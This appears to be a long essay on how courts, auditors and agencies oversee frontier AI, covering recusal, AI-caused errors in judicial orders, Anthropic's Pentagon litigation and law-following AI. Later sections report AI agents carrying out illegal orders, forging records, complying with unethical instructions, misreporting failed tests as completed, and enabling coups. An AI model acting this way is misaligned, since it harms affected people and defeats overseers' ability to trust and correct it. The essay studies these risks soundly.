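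A judge who owns even one share of a company can't hear its cases, and this rule matters more for frontier AI now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, as they have since November 2026. A judge with $500,000 in an index fund that holds 3% of its money in Anthropic has $15,000 invested in the company indirectly, but can still hear its cases because the law exempts ordinary mutual funds. The rule therefore doesn't depend on the size of a judge's interest, though the exemption is sensible because few judges could save for retirement without funds.

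Indirect stakes are harder to assess. In 2026 a federal judge who owned shares in the investment company BlackRock kept several patent lawsuits brought by Monolithic Power Systems, although BlackRock had disclosed a stake of more than 10% in Monolithic, according to Law360's *Judge Says BlackRock Stake Doesn't Warrant IP Case Recusal*. By similar reasoning, a judge who owns shares in Google's parent company, which invested early in Anthropic, might be free to hear an Anthropic case. In 2024 Judge Reed O'Connor, who owned shares in Tesla, kept a lawsuit brought by X, another of Elon Musk's companies, because Tesla wasn't a party. He did step aside from another X lawsuit, in which he owned shares in a defendant, Unilever.

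A ruling on one developer can also move other developers' share prices. If a court struck down Illinois's audit requirement in a case brought by OpenAI, a judge with Google shares might gain as much as one with shares in OpenAI. The law requires the judge with Google shares to step aside only if the ruling could "substantially" affect that interest, and the judge normally decides whether it could.

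Recusal can also give a party some power to choose its judge. In March 2026 Kathaleen McCormick, the chief judge of Delaware's corporate court, gave up three shareholder cases against Musk and Tesla's directors. The shareholders' objections included Musk's work for the AI company xAI. The defendants had complained that McCormick's LinkedIn account had supported a post celebrating a verdict against Musk. The Spokesman-Review's *Delaware judge accused of bias reassigns Musk cases* reports that she denied any bias and said she hadn't read the post, but wanted to avoid disproportionate media attention. If judges step aside whenever a famous litigant complains loudly enough, AI developers will use complaints to remove judges they don't want.

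### Orders with errors from AI tools

In July 2025 two federal judges withdrew orders containing errors that AI tools had introduced. Judge Julien Neals's opinion in a securities case in New Jersey misquoted earlier decisions and got some of their outcomes wrong. Judge Henry Wingate's order temporarily blocking a state law in Mississippi named people who weren't involved in the case and misquoted the law.

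Lawyers in the two cases spotted the errors. Wingate at first called them clerical. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published in October, Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT against his policy, and Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity. Both judges tightened their checks on drafts, and neither seems to have received any formal penalty. Lawyers who file invented cases are punished more harshly; in 2023, for example, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

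A Georgia case from the same summer had a similar result. A trial judge signed an order, apparently drafted by one side's lawyer, that relied on cases that didn't exist. The state's court of appeals threw out the order and fined the lawyer $2,500, but the judge suffered only the embarrassment of being reversed.

Published reasons and appeals worked well against citations to nonexistent cases, because anyone can look up a case. A judge's mistake about whether a safety test was adequate would be less obvious.

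### When the highest court is wrong

An appeal can correct a trial judge's mistake but not a top court's. The Court of Justice established an unusual remedy under EU law in *Köbler v Austria* (2003). Gerhard Köbler, a professor at an Austrian university, had asked for a pay supplement that required 15 years' service. Austria counted only service at its own universities, and its Supreme Administrative Court rejected his claim. Köbler then sued Austria for the money in an ordinary court in Vienna, arguing that the top court had broken EU law on free movement of workers.

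In Köbler v Austria, the Court of Justice held that a state must pay damages if its court of last resort breaks an EU rule that gives people rights, the breach is "manifest", and it directly causes the loss. Whether a breach is manifest depends partly on how clear the rule was, whether the mistake was excusable, and whether the national court ignored its duty to refer the question to the Court of Justice. Köbler lost because the Austrian court's misreading of EU law was not manifest.

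Successful claims of this kind are rare. When one succeeds, taxpayers compensate the victim, so the judges have no personal stake in the outcome. It probably affects them mainly because another court has to say publicly that they got the law badly wrong. These claims also put a lower court in the awkward position of judging its own superiors.

US law has no equivalent of *Köbler*, and in Europe the ruling covers only national courts. Those courts will hear disputes about notified bodies and AI products, but EU courts will review the Commission's fines on frontier developers. If the Court of Justice itself misreads the AI Act, the practical remedy is for governments and the European Parliament to amend the Act.

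### Two courts for emergency orders

Under the FRONTIER Act, only the federal district court in Washington, D.C. could review an order suspending a dangerous model, with appeals to the D.C. Circuit. Giving these cases to two courts would let their judges gain experience and would prevent conflicting rulings between regions. But courts in other circuits would not consider the same questions, and a president who wanted friendlier judges for AI cases could focus on filling vacancies on those two courts.

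A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how much a second opinion can matter. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded permission to use Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the declarations in two courts.

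In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was illegal. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she found the company had no backdoor into models running on national security systems, and that the government's real motive was to punish it for criticism. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that the Pentagon's risk assessment rested on a "core misunderstanding" of the technology, which Anthropic could have corrected if anyone had asked.

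Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "had ample support" for finding a national security risk. The law covers products that someone may "manipulate" so that they don't work as intended. The majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive.

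The two rulings don't strictly conflict. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) explains that the law in the California case concerns an "adversary", which implies hostile intent, while the law in the Washington case applies to "any person". But anyone can see where the judges differed, because each court gave reasons and one judge in Washington dissented. If the Pentagon had used only the law in the Washington case, no Californian court would have examined what the Pentagon knew about the technology.

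The appeals court's decision came 206 days after the Pentagon's formal finding of 3 March, more than twice the 90 days that a final emergency order would last without renewal. Courts usually drop a dispute once the order behind it has expired, unless it is a kind that keeps recurring and always ends too soon to review. Trial judges can move faster, and Lin had temporarily blocked the Pentagon's measures within a month. A single trial judge would therefore probably settle most emergency cases, and the prospect of reversal would constrain that judge less than in ordinary litigation.

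### Rulings that others must carry out

Judges have no staff of their own to make a government department or a developer obey their rulings. This gives them a reason to follow the rule of recognition they share with other officials, but it can also make them timid toward a government that might ignore them.

Winning in court doesn't always change what the government does. FedScoop's *Record ‘has gotten worse for the government’ in Anthropic dispute, judge says* reports that at a hearing in July, four months after Lin's temporary order, a government lawyer told her the Pentagon still planned to finish removing Anthropic's products by 30 September. That plan didn't necessarily defy her order, because the other declaration remained in force and, as National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW* notes, even Lin's final ruling doesn't require anyone to use Claude.

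Emergency orders would have a similar imbalance. A developer would willingly restart its model if a judge lifted an order, but if the judge upheld it, someone would have to check that the developer wasn't still using the model internally. The bill provides fines of up to $10 million per violation per day and makes wilful violations a crime, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, but officials would have to detect a violation before they could penalize it.

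### Fines in the European Union

Frontier developers can challenge the Commission's fines in the EU's General Court. They can then appeal that court's ruling to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law. On complex technical questions, EU courts have traditionally left the Commission some room for judgement and asked whether its evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete enough to support its conclusion.

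A case against the chipmaker Intel suggests that this review can be demanding. The Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 over rebates to computer makers, relying partly on an economic test of whether an equally efficient rival could have competed. The General Court upheld the fine in 2014 without examining Intel's criticisms of the test. The Court of Justice sent the case back in 2017 because the General Court should have examined them. The General Court then went through the calculations, found errors and gaps, and cancelled the fine in 2022. The Court of Justice upheld that decision in 2024.

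The appeal forced judges to study technical evidence they had first tried to avoid. But it took 15 years, and a frontier model is out of date within one or two. The Court of Justice also keeps its votes secret, so outsiders can't tell a unanimous judgment from a narrow one.

### Challenges to the AI laws themselves

Judges will also decide whether to uphold the American AI laws. No court appears to have ruled yet on the validity of SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315, but several 2026 cases on related laws give some idea of how courts might rule.

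xAI sued to block a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, arguing that it violates free speech and exposes trade secrets. Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block it in March. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* explains that he accepted that training data could be a trade secret but found that xAI had offered "generalizations and hypotheticals" instead of showing what was special about its own. xAI appealed. The appeals judges sounded doubtful at a hearing on 18 November, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*.

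Nine days before that hearing, the same appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, had issued a split ruling on California's climate disclosure laws, described in National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Upholds California’s Scope 1 and Scope 2 Emissions Reporting Requirements*. The state can require companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy, because such reports are commercial speech, which has weaker protection. It probably cannot require them to report the emissions of suppliers and customers, or to publish reports on their climate risks.

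SB 53 could fall on either side of the line this precedent draws. A developer's account of its own safety testing resembles a report of its own emissions, but its assessment of the chance that a stranger will use the model to build a weapon looks more like the climate-risk reports. A judge could rule either way in good faith, so the precedent limits the available arguments but does not determine the outcome.

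Other courts never reached the hard question. In Minnesota, a judge refused to block a ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that the department joined xAI's challenge to a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems, its first intervention against a state AI law. Both sides then asked the court to delay enforcement, and the legislature replaced the law with a narrower one. These were respectable ways to handle the cases, but Posner's theory would also predict them of busy judges.

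### How much is an audit worth in court?

SB 813 makes an IVO's audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. Mondaq says the exact meaning is unclear and suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. At a minimum, a judge can't dismiss a victim's case just because the developer passed an audit, and probably can't keep the audit from a jury as irrelevant.

Between those limits, the weight of a pass should depend on how strict the auditor is. Suppose half of all developers who end up in court were careful and half were careless. A strict auditor passes 90% of the careful ones and 20% of the careless ones, so a pass raises the chance that the developer was careful from 50% to 82%. A lenient auditor passes 98% of the careful ones and 90% of the careless ones, so a pass raises the chance only to 52%, and a jury should give it almost no weight.

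A judge who lets the jury hear about the passed audit should therefore also let it hear how often the auditor fails anyone, and who chose and paid the auditor. The victim could appeal if the judge kept that evidence out, so the rule binds judges fairly well on what the jury may hear. But it hardly binds anyone on what the audit is worth. If the jury heard everything and still trusted the lenient auditor, an appeal would rarely succeed, because appeals courts seldom reconsider how a jury weighed evidence, and juries don't normally give reasons.

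### Judges who can't assess the evidence

Few judges have any scientific training. When deciding whether a jury may hear an expert, judges often consider whether a theory is falsifiable and what a test's error rate is. But in a 2001 survey of 400 American state judges by Sophia Gatowski and colleagues, only about one in twenty could clearly explain either concept.

Some technical questions are still simple enough for a judge to follow with a good diagram. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit overturned an order against Perplexity, whose AI agent shops on Amazon for its users. The trial judge had thought Perplexity was probably accessing Amazon's computers without permission. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* describes how the appeals judges traced the agent's steps. The agent takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity,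 which returns instructions, and only the user's browser contacts Amazon. The judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers.

It is much harder for a judge to decide whether a model's behaviour is safe. In the Pentagon case, government lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department can't evaluate them as it would hardware, according to Texas Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). A judge reviewing an emergency order could hear from two experts like the auditors described earlier, who put the yearly chance of catastrophe at 0.05% and 0.5% without either making a mistake.

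It is fair to expect a judge to identify the assumption on which the experts differ, check whether the Secretary of Commerce explained preferring one expert's view to the other's, and answer the losing side's best argument in writing, but not to choose the right number. An appeals court can tell whether the judge took these three steps even if it can't evaluate the model. If the judge writes only that one expert was "more credible", the appeals court has almost nothing to review.

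Appeal also loses much of its value if every court relies on the same experts. Suppose a trial judge and an appeals court each get a technical question wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 4% of cases. If they always follow the same expert, who is wrong 20% of the time, both are wrong in 20% of cases. If they share an expert half the time, both are wrong in 12%. American appeals courts already come close to always following the same expert as the trial judge, since they take no new evidence and overturn a trial judge's factual findings only for clear error.

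Experts have their own reasons to be cautious, because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer, own shares in one, or need its permission to test the next model. Federal judges can appoint their own expert, who would not depend on a party's fees but would still depend on developers for access to their models.

Courts could widen the pool of experts by appointing statisticians and computer security specialists, whose careers don't depend on AI companies. They may not know how likely a model is to deceive its developer, but they can tell whether 200 failed attempts support an expert's claim. A judge could also order the developer to let two groups, both bound by confidentiality, run the same test separately and publish as much of the results as security allows. Experts who had no part in the case could then check the judge's reasoning, and a later court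 would have better evidence than the first expert's word.

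## What changes when AI does the overseers' work?

A Commerce Department official who wanted to license an IVO that had hidden its ties to a developer might tell an analyst to delete the two pages about those ties from the file. The analyst might refuse out of conscience, or from fear that a later inquiry would end their career. If an AI system wrote the file, the official would only have to change the system's instructions to leave those pages out.

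An AI system has no salary, pension or professional licence, and nobody can imprison it. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that the law can hold someone to account only if they have "responsiveness to penalty". Officials give up some freedom to act on their own opinions in return for secure jobs and little blame for decisions that follow the rules. This bargain works because people value their time, rank and income. An agency can correct or switch off a faulty AI system, but that prospect gives the system no reliable reason to behave well.

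Some lawyers have looked for penalties that might still work on AI agents. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) points to Spanish investment funds, which regulators can fine because they have their own assets, even though they are not legal persons. An AI agent could similarly have a pool of money or computing time for a regulator to seize. Such a fine would compensate victims and worry whoever funded the pool, but it would influence the agent only if its developer had trained it to protect its budget.

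### Agents that carry out illegal orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) calls an agent an "AI henchman" if it serves the person directing it and breaks the law whenever this helps that person. A henchman avoids breaches that others could easily detect and trace, because these might lose its boss money or damage the boss's reputation. But only the boss has anything to lose, and when the boss is a public official, immunity often makes the potential loss small.

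One example is a prisoner who will go blind without daily medicine. The warden forges a doctor's note telling the pharmacist to stop the treatment, as punishment for an insult. The prisoner can sue a human warden under federal civil rights law, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI system runs the prison and forges the note, the prisoner can't sue it, because the statute covers only a "person". The medical staff were deceived and the state in the example is immune, so the prisoner has nobody to sue, assuming the people who put the system in charge are not liable either. A legislature could make one of them liable, but that person may have had no way to foresee the forged note.

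People sometimes refuse dishonest orders that machines carry out. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared how human agents and large language models responded to instructions to cheat on someone else's behalf. The models were far more likely than the people to comply with fully unethical instructions. Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now well out of date, so the gap may be different today.

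The experiments also suggest that an official may not need to give an unlawful order. According to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*, more than 80% of people cheated when they could set the machine a general goal, and fewer did when they had to specify rules for it. If an official told an AI to "keep this developer's approvals on schedule", it might remove a warning from the file, and the official could later deny having asked for that.

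### When an order no longer needs many people

*AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, which spreads power through a society. The officials in Dragu and Polborn's model hold back from unlawful work partly because they expect their colleagues to do the same. An AI system that is not deterred by the threat of later prosecution has no such reason to hold back.

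Suppose an unlawful order needs the cooperation of 20 officials, and each has a 10% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 cooperate is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If 20 copies of one AI model do the work instead, and there is a 10% chance that the model refuses such orders, the copies will probably all refuse or all cooperate, so the chance that all 20 cooperate is about 90%. One refusal doesn't always stop an order, but among people it can warn others and encourage them to refuse.

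Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how automation can remove this check even without AI. From 2015 the government calculated welfare debts by spreading people's yearly income evenly across fortnights, a method with no legal basis. Staff had previously examined about 20,000 cases a year, and automation let the government start about that many every week. Some employees objected that the debts were wrong, but the scheme no longer needed an employee to review each one. It continued until 2019, and a royal commission condemned it in 2023.

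AI henchmen would also weaken the incentives of the remaining human overseers. In the game between two overseers, following the rules is the better choice only if the penalty for breaking them is at least 8/p − 4, where p is the chance that the other overseer follows them. If every colleague does, a penalty of 4 is enough. If half of an overseer's possible colleagues are AI henchmen, which soften reports and never report anyone, p is only 0.5 even when all the humans are honest, and the penalty must be at least 12. If three quarters are henchmen, it must be at least 28.

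### Building the refusal into the agent

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers build "law-following AIs", agents designed to refuse illegal orders and to refuse illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. Existing law mostly imposes duties on persons, so *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) compares telling an AI to follow the law today to telling a cow to follow it. Legislators would have to give agents legal duties, though not rights.

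Before using an AI agent for sensitive work, a government agency would have to test it and confirm that it reached a minimum score. O'Keefe and colleagues compare this to the rules that keep people with serious criminal convictions out of the FBI. Courts could also cancel official decisions that a henchman had made, and the government's own agents could refuse to deal with uncertified ones. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that a total ban on government AI, though simpler, would be wise, because officials may need AI to keep up with the private systems they oversee.

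They are less sure that private companies need the same requirement. An auditing firm can lose clients, its reputation and perhaps its licence over an AI's mistakes, much as it can over an employee's. According to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), some participants thought that liability for their agents would give companies enough reason to be careful. Others pointed out that insurers often pay such claims, and that insurance seems to have done little to improve cybersecurity. Few disputed that liability would deter a government's AI agents less than its human agents.

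Law-following agents could make human overseers more honest. In the two-overseer game with a penalty of 20, if a third of the group always follows the rules and reports breaches, everyone else does best to follow the rules too. Agents could make up that third, but the proposal only requires them to refuse illegal orders, not to report them. If only the official who gave the order learns of the refusal, that official can give the job to another system or do it personally. Sending a record of each refusal to an inspector general would make this riskier for the official.

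### Who decides what the law requires?

An agent could rely on its own reading of the law, but it might reach an eccentric conclusion and act on it in every office that uses the agent. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer that the agent predict what a court would decide. The agent would have to leave improper influences out of its prediction, since expecting its boss to bribe the judge or obtain a pardon does not show that an act is lawful. Another limit of this approach is that many rules that bind the executive branch never reach a court.

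An AI agent that follows the courts will follow them even when they are wrong. The Supreme Court allowed the wartime imprisonment of Japanese Americans, so an agent that accurately predicted and followed its rulings would have helped carry it out. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) lists unjust laws among the field's open questions and warns that systems that never resist the law could create new problems. A human official may refuse a wrongful order even if a court would permit it.

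A harder question is whether AI agents must accept the US president's interpretations of law, which can bind the executive branch. If they must, a president who wants to act unlawfully can first obtain a legal opinion approving it. If they don't have to, the developer decides, through training, when the elected president has misread the law. O'Keefe and colleagues leave this question open. Human officials don't fully solve the problem either, but they disagree with one another, so some may resist a doubtful order and many more may resist a flagrant one.

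A ruling by one district judge could change how every AI agent in government behaves. To limit this power, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that three judges, drawn at random from across the country, hear disputes over the law that governs these agents.

Hernandez Delgado objects that law-following AI doesn't avoid arguments about values. An agent that follows the letter of a rule may defeat its purpose, like the developer that stops testing after exactly 500 attempts. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes a prediction that an AI told to seek "maximum profit legally" would find loopholes that people could not understand. But an agent that follows the spirit of a rule has to judge the rule's purpose, which people often disagree about.

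Strict obedience can also change what a law does in practice. Participants in the 2025 workshop on law-following AI noted that people resent perfect enforcement even of traffic laws they support. Legislators may have passed some rules without expecting officials to apply them every time. Connecticut's police ignored the state's ban on contraceptives, but an AI agent that treated enforcing every statute as its legal duty would have enforced it.

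The frontier AI developers that regulators oversee would also build the constraint. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* describes Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave. The constitution tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, gain power illegitimately. That is a serious commitment, but Anthropic can change it.

Tests suggest that AI agents can break the law even when nobody intends them to. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) tested whether agents broke EU law while carrying out ordinary requests, and found that current training methods did not make them reliably obey it. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) found that agents tend to put finishing a task ahead of obeying US copyright law. If an agency bought whichever agent scored best on such a test, developers would have a reason to train for the test. Somebody independent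 would have to write new questions and keep them secret, which again raises the problem of who chooses and pays the tester.

### Using AI to check the overseers

AI could also make it much easier to catch an overseer who breaks the rules. Suppose an auditor keeps transcripts of 20,000 attempts to misuse a model and reports no serious failures, although 20 transcripts contain one. A reviewer has time to read about 200. If the reviewer picks them at random, the chance of finding even one failure is 18%. Suppose instead that an AI system reads every transcript and flags 70% of those with a serious failure and, wrongly, 1% of the rest. It would flag about 214 transcripts, and the reviewer would find 14 failures by reading roughly as much as before.

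The difference affects the auditor's incentives too. Under Becker and Stigler's condition, an auditor who would gain $200,000 from the omission must stand to lose $1.1 million to be deterred if the chance of detection is 18%. If the 20 failures all look alike, the AI may recognise all of them or none, so the chance of detection is 70% and the necessary loss falls to about $290,000. The chance would be close to zero if the auditor had used the same AI model to read the transcripts, because the second reading would probably repeat the mistakes of the first.

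Auditors may also use one developer's model to check that developer's records. The independence rules described earlier mostly concern people's jobs, shares and fees. California's SB 813 also mentions operational dependence, which could arguably cover an IVO that assesses Anthropic and can't work without Claude. Schmitz and Bryson warn that AI products may favour their providers' interests, and that a provider could withdraw a product that a government relies on. An auditor could avoid this dependence by running a model with downloadable weights on its own computers.

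Comparing many decisions can reveal unfairness that no single file would show. Elzayn and colleagues found in 2023 that the US tax authority audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The authority doesn't record race, so they estimated it from names and addresses. Much of the gap came from how the authority's software selected returns. In Chicago, a model that predicts which restaurants will fail a food inspection takes into account who the inspector is, because some inspectors find serious violations far more often than others. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so collecting enough audits for such comparisons would take years. Checking the records within each audit is therefore likely to be more useful at first.

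### How accurate are the tools that agencies already use?

American agencies have used AI in enforcement for years. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024) reports that a 2020 study counted 157 uses of AI across 64 federal agencies, and that a later government survey found more than 1,200 current and planned uses, though not all of these concern enforcement. The SEC uses machine learning to look for suspicious filings and insider trading, and the Environmental Protection Agency has experimented with software that chooses which facilities to inspect.

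Published accuracy figures are scarce and often hard to interpret. In 2017 an SEC economist, Scott Bauguess, said that the agency's algorithms were five times better than chance at finding language in investment advisers' filings that might merit a referral to enforcement staff. If 1% of all filings deserved a referral, 5% of the flagged ones would, and the other 95% would be false alarms. Investigators can use a tool like that to choose which filings to read first, but they shouldn't rely on it to determine guilt.

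Hino, Benami and Brooks estimated in 2018 that machine learning could help water pollution inspectors find more than seven times as many violations. The estimate fell to about twice as many when every facility kept some chance of inspection and states kept their existing budgets. The smaller figure is more relevant because a company that knows the software will never select it has less reason to comply. Both figures are projections from past inspections, not field results.

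Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let its MiDAS software decide who was guilty of fraud. The software automatically accused about 40,000 people, and a later review found that 85% of these accusations were wrong. Employees had some part in about 22,600 other cases, and 44% of those were wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed, but human involvement did not make the system safe. Taxpayers funded the $20 million settlement that the state agreed to in 2022.

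### Who answers for a draft that somebody approved?

Agencies often respond to such failures by requiring a person to approve each decision. Karanicolas warns that this review is not always meaningful. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had used software to reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account, but a signature given that quickly is not evidence that the doctor reviewed the claim.

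*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that delegating work to an AI agent moves the checking to other stages. Somebody has to decide beforehand what the agent may do and check the result afterwards. A short summary can hide the step that mattered. A regulator who reads "all required tests completed" can't tell that the agent counted a test as completed even though it crashed halfway through.

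People also tend to trust automated advice too much, which psychologists call automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit. Students without an automated aid missed 3% of important events, while those with one missed 41% of the events it failed to point out. Experts are vulnerable too. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists judged 82% of mammograms correctly when an AI system suggested the right answer, but 46% when it suggested a wrong one.

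The evidence from government is more mixed. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) gave Dutch civil servants advice from either an algorithm or a human expert, and found them no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. These civil servants may have been unusually wary of algorithms after a recent scandal in which Dutch officials, partly guided by an algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud.

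Accountability can reduce the bias. In a later experiment, Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer such errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. But reviewers also need time to check. A reviewer who must approve 60 drafts in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each. If 5% of the drafts are wrong and the reviewer catches two thirds of the errors, one wrong decision still gets through every day. Punishing the reviewer for each one would mostly lead reviewers to reject anything doubtful or quit.

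Schmitz and Bryson use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility disappears between people and machines. Two federal judges may have created one when they attributed AI errors in their orders to an intern and a law clerk. Schmitz and Bryson blame such gaps on the design of an institution and its technology, not on AI as such. They want clear lines of human responsibility and a way for people who work with an AI system to verify that it works. They would also keep AI out of tasks where it would weaken an agency's legitimacy or long-term stability. A variety of moral outlooks among officials helps an agency question bad instructions, and they see a danger that AI will reduce that variety.

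Responsibility is harder to assign when several organisations use agents. A developer's agent might send test records to an auditor's agent, which sends a summary to a regulator's agent, and the record of a failed test could be lost at any stage. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes that no technical system yet assigns liability among agents and the people behind them as they act. Each organisation could at least keep copies of what its agent received and sent, so that an investigator could find where the record was lost.

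Each person could then be held responsible for what they controlled. The reviewer would answer for errors that a careful person could have caught in the time available, the manager for setting a quota of 60 drafts a day, and the official who bought the system for failing to test it. An agency could measure the reviewers' care by slipping in drafts with known errors, much as airport security services insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. If reviewers approved most of the faulty drafts, the agency would know that their approval was a poor check, and could cut the quota before a real error harmed somebody.
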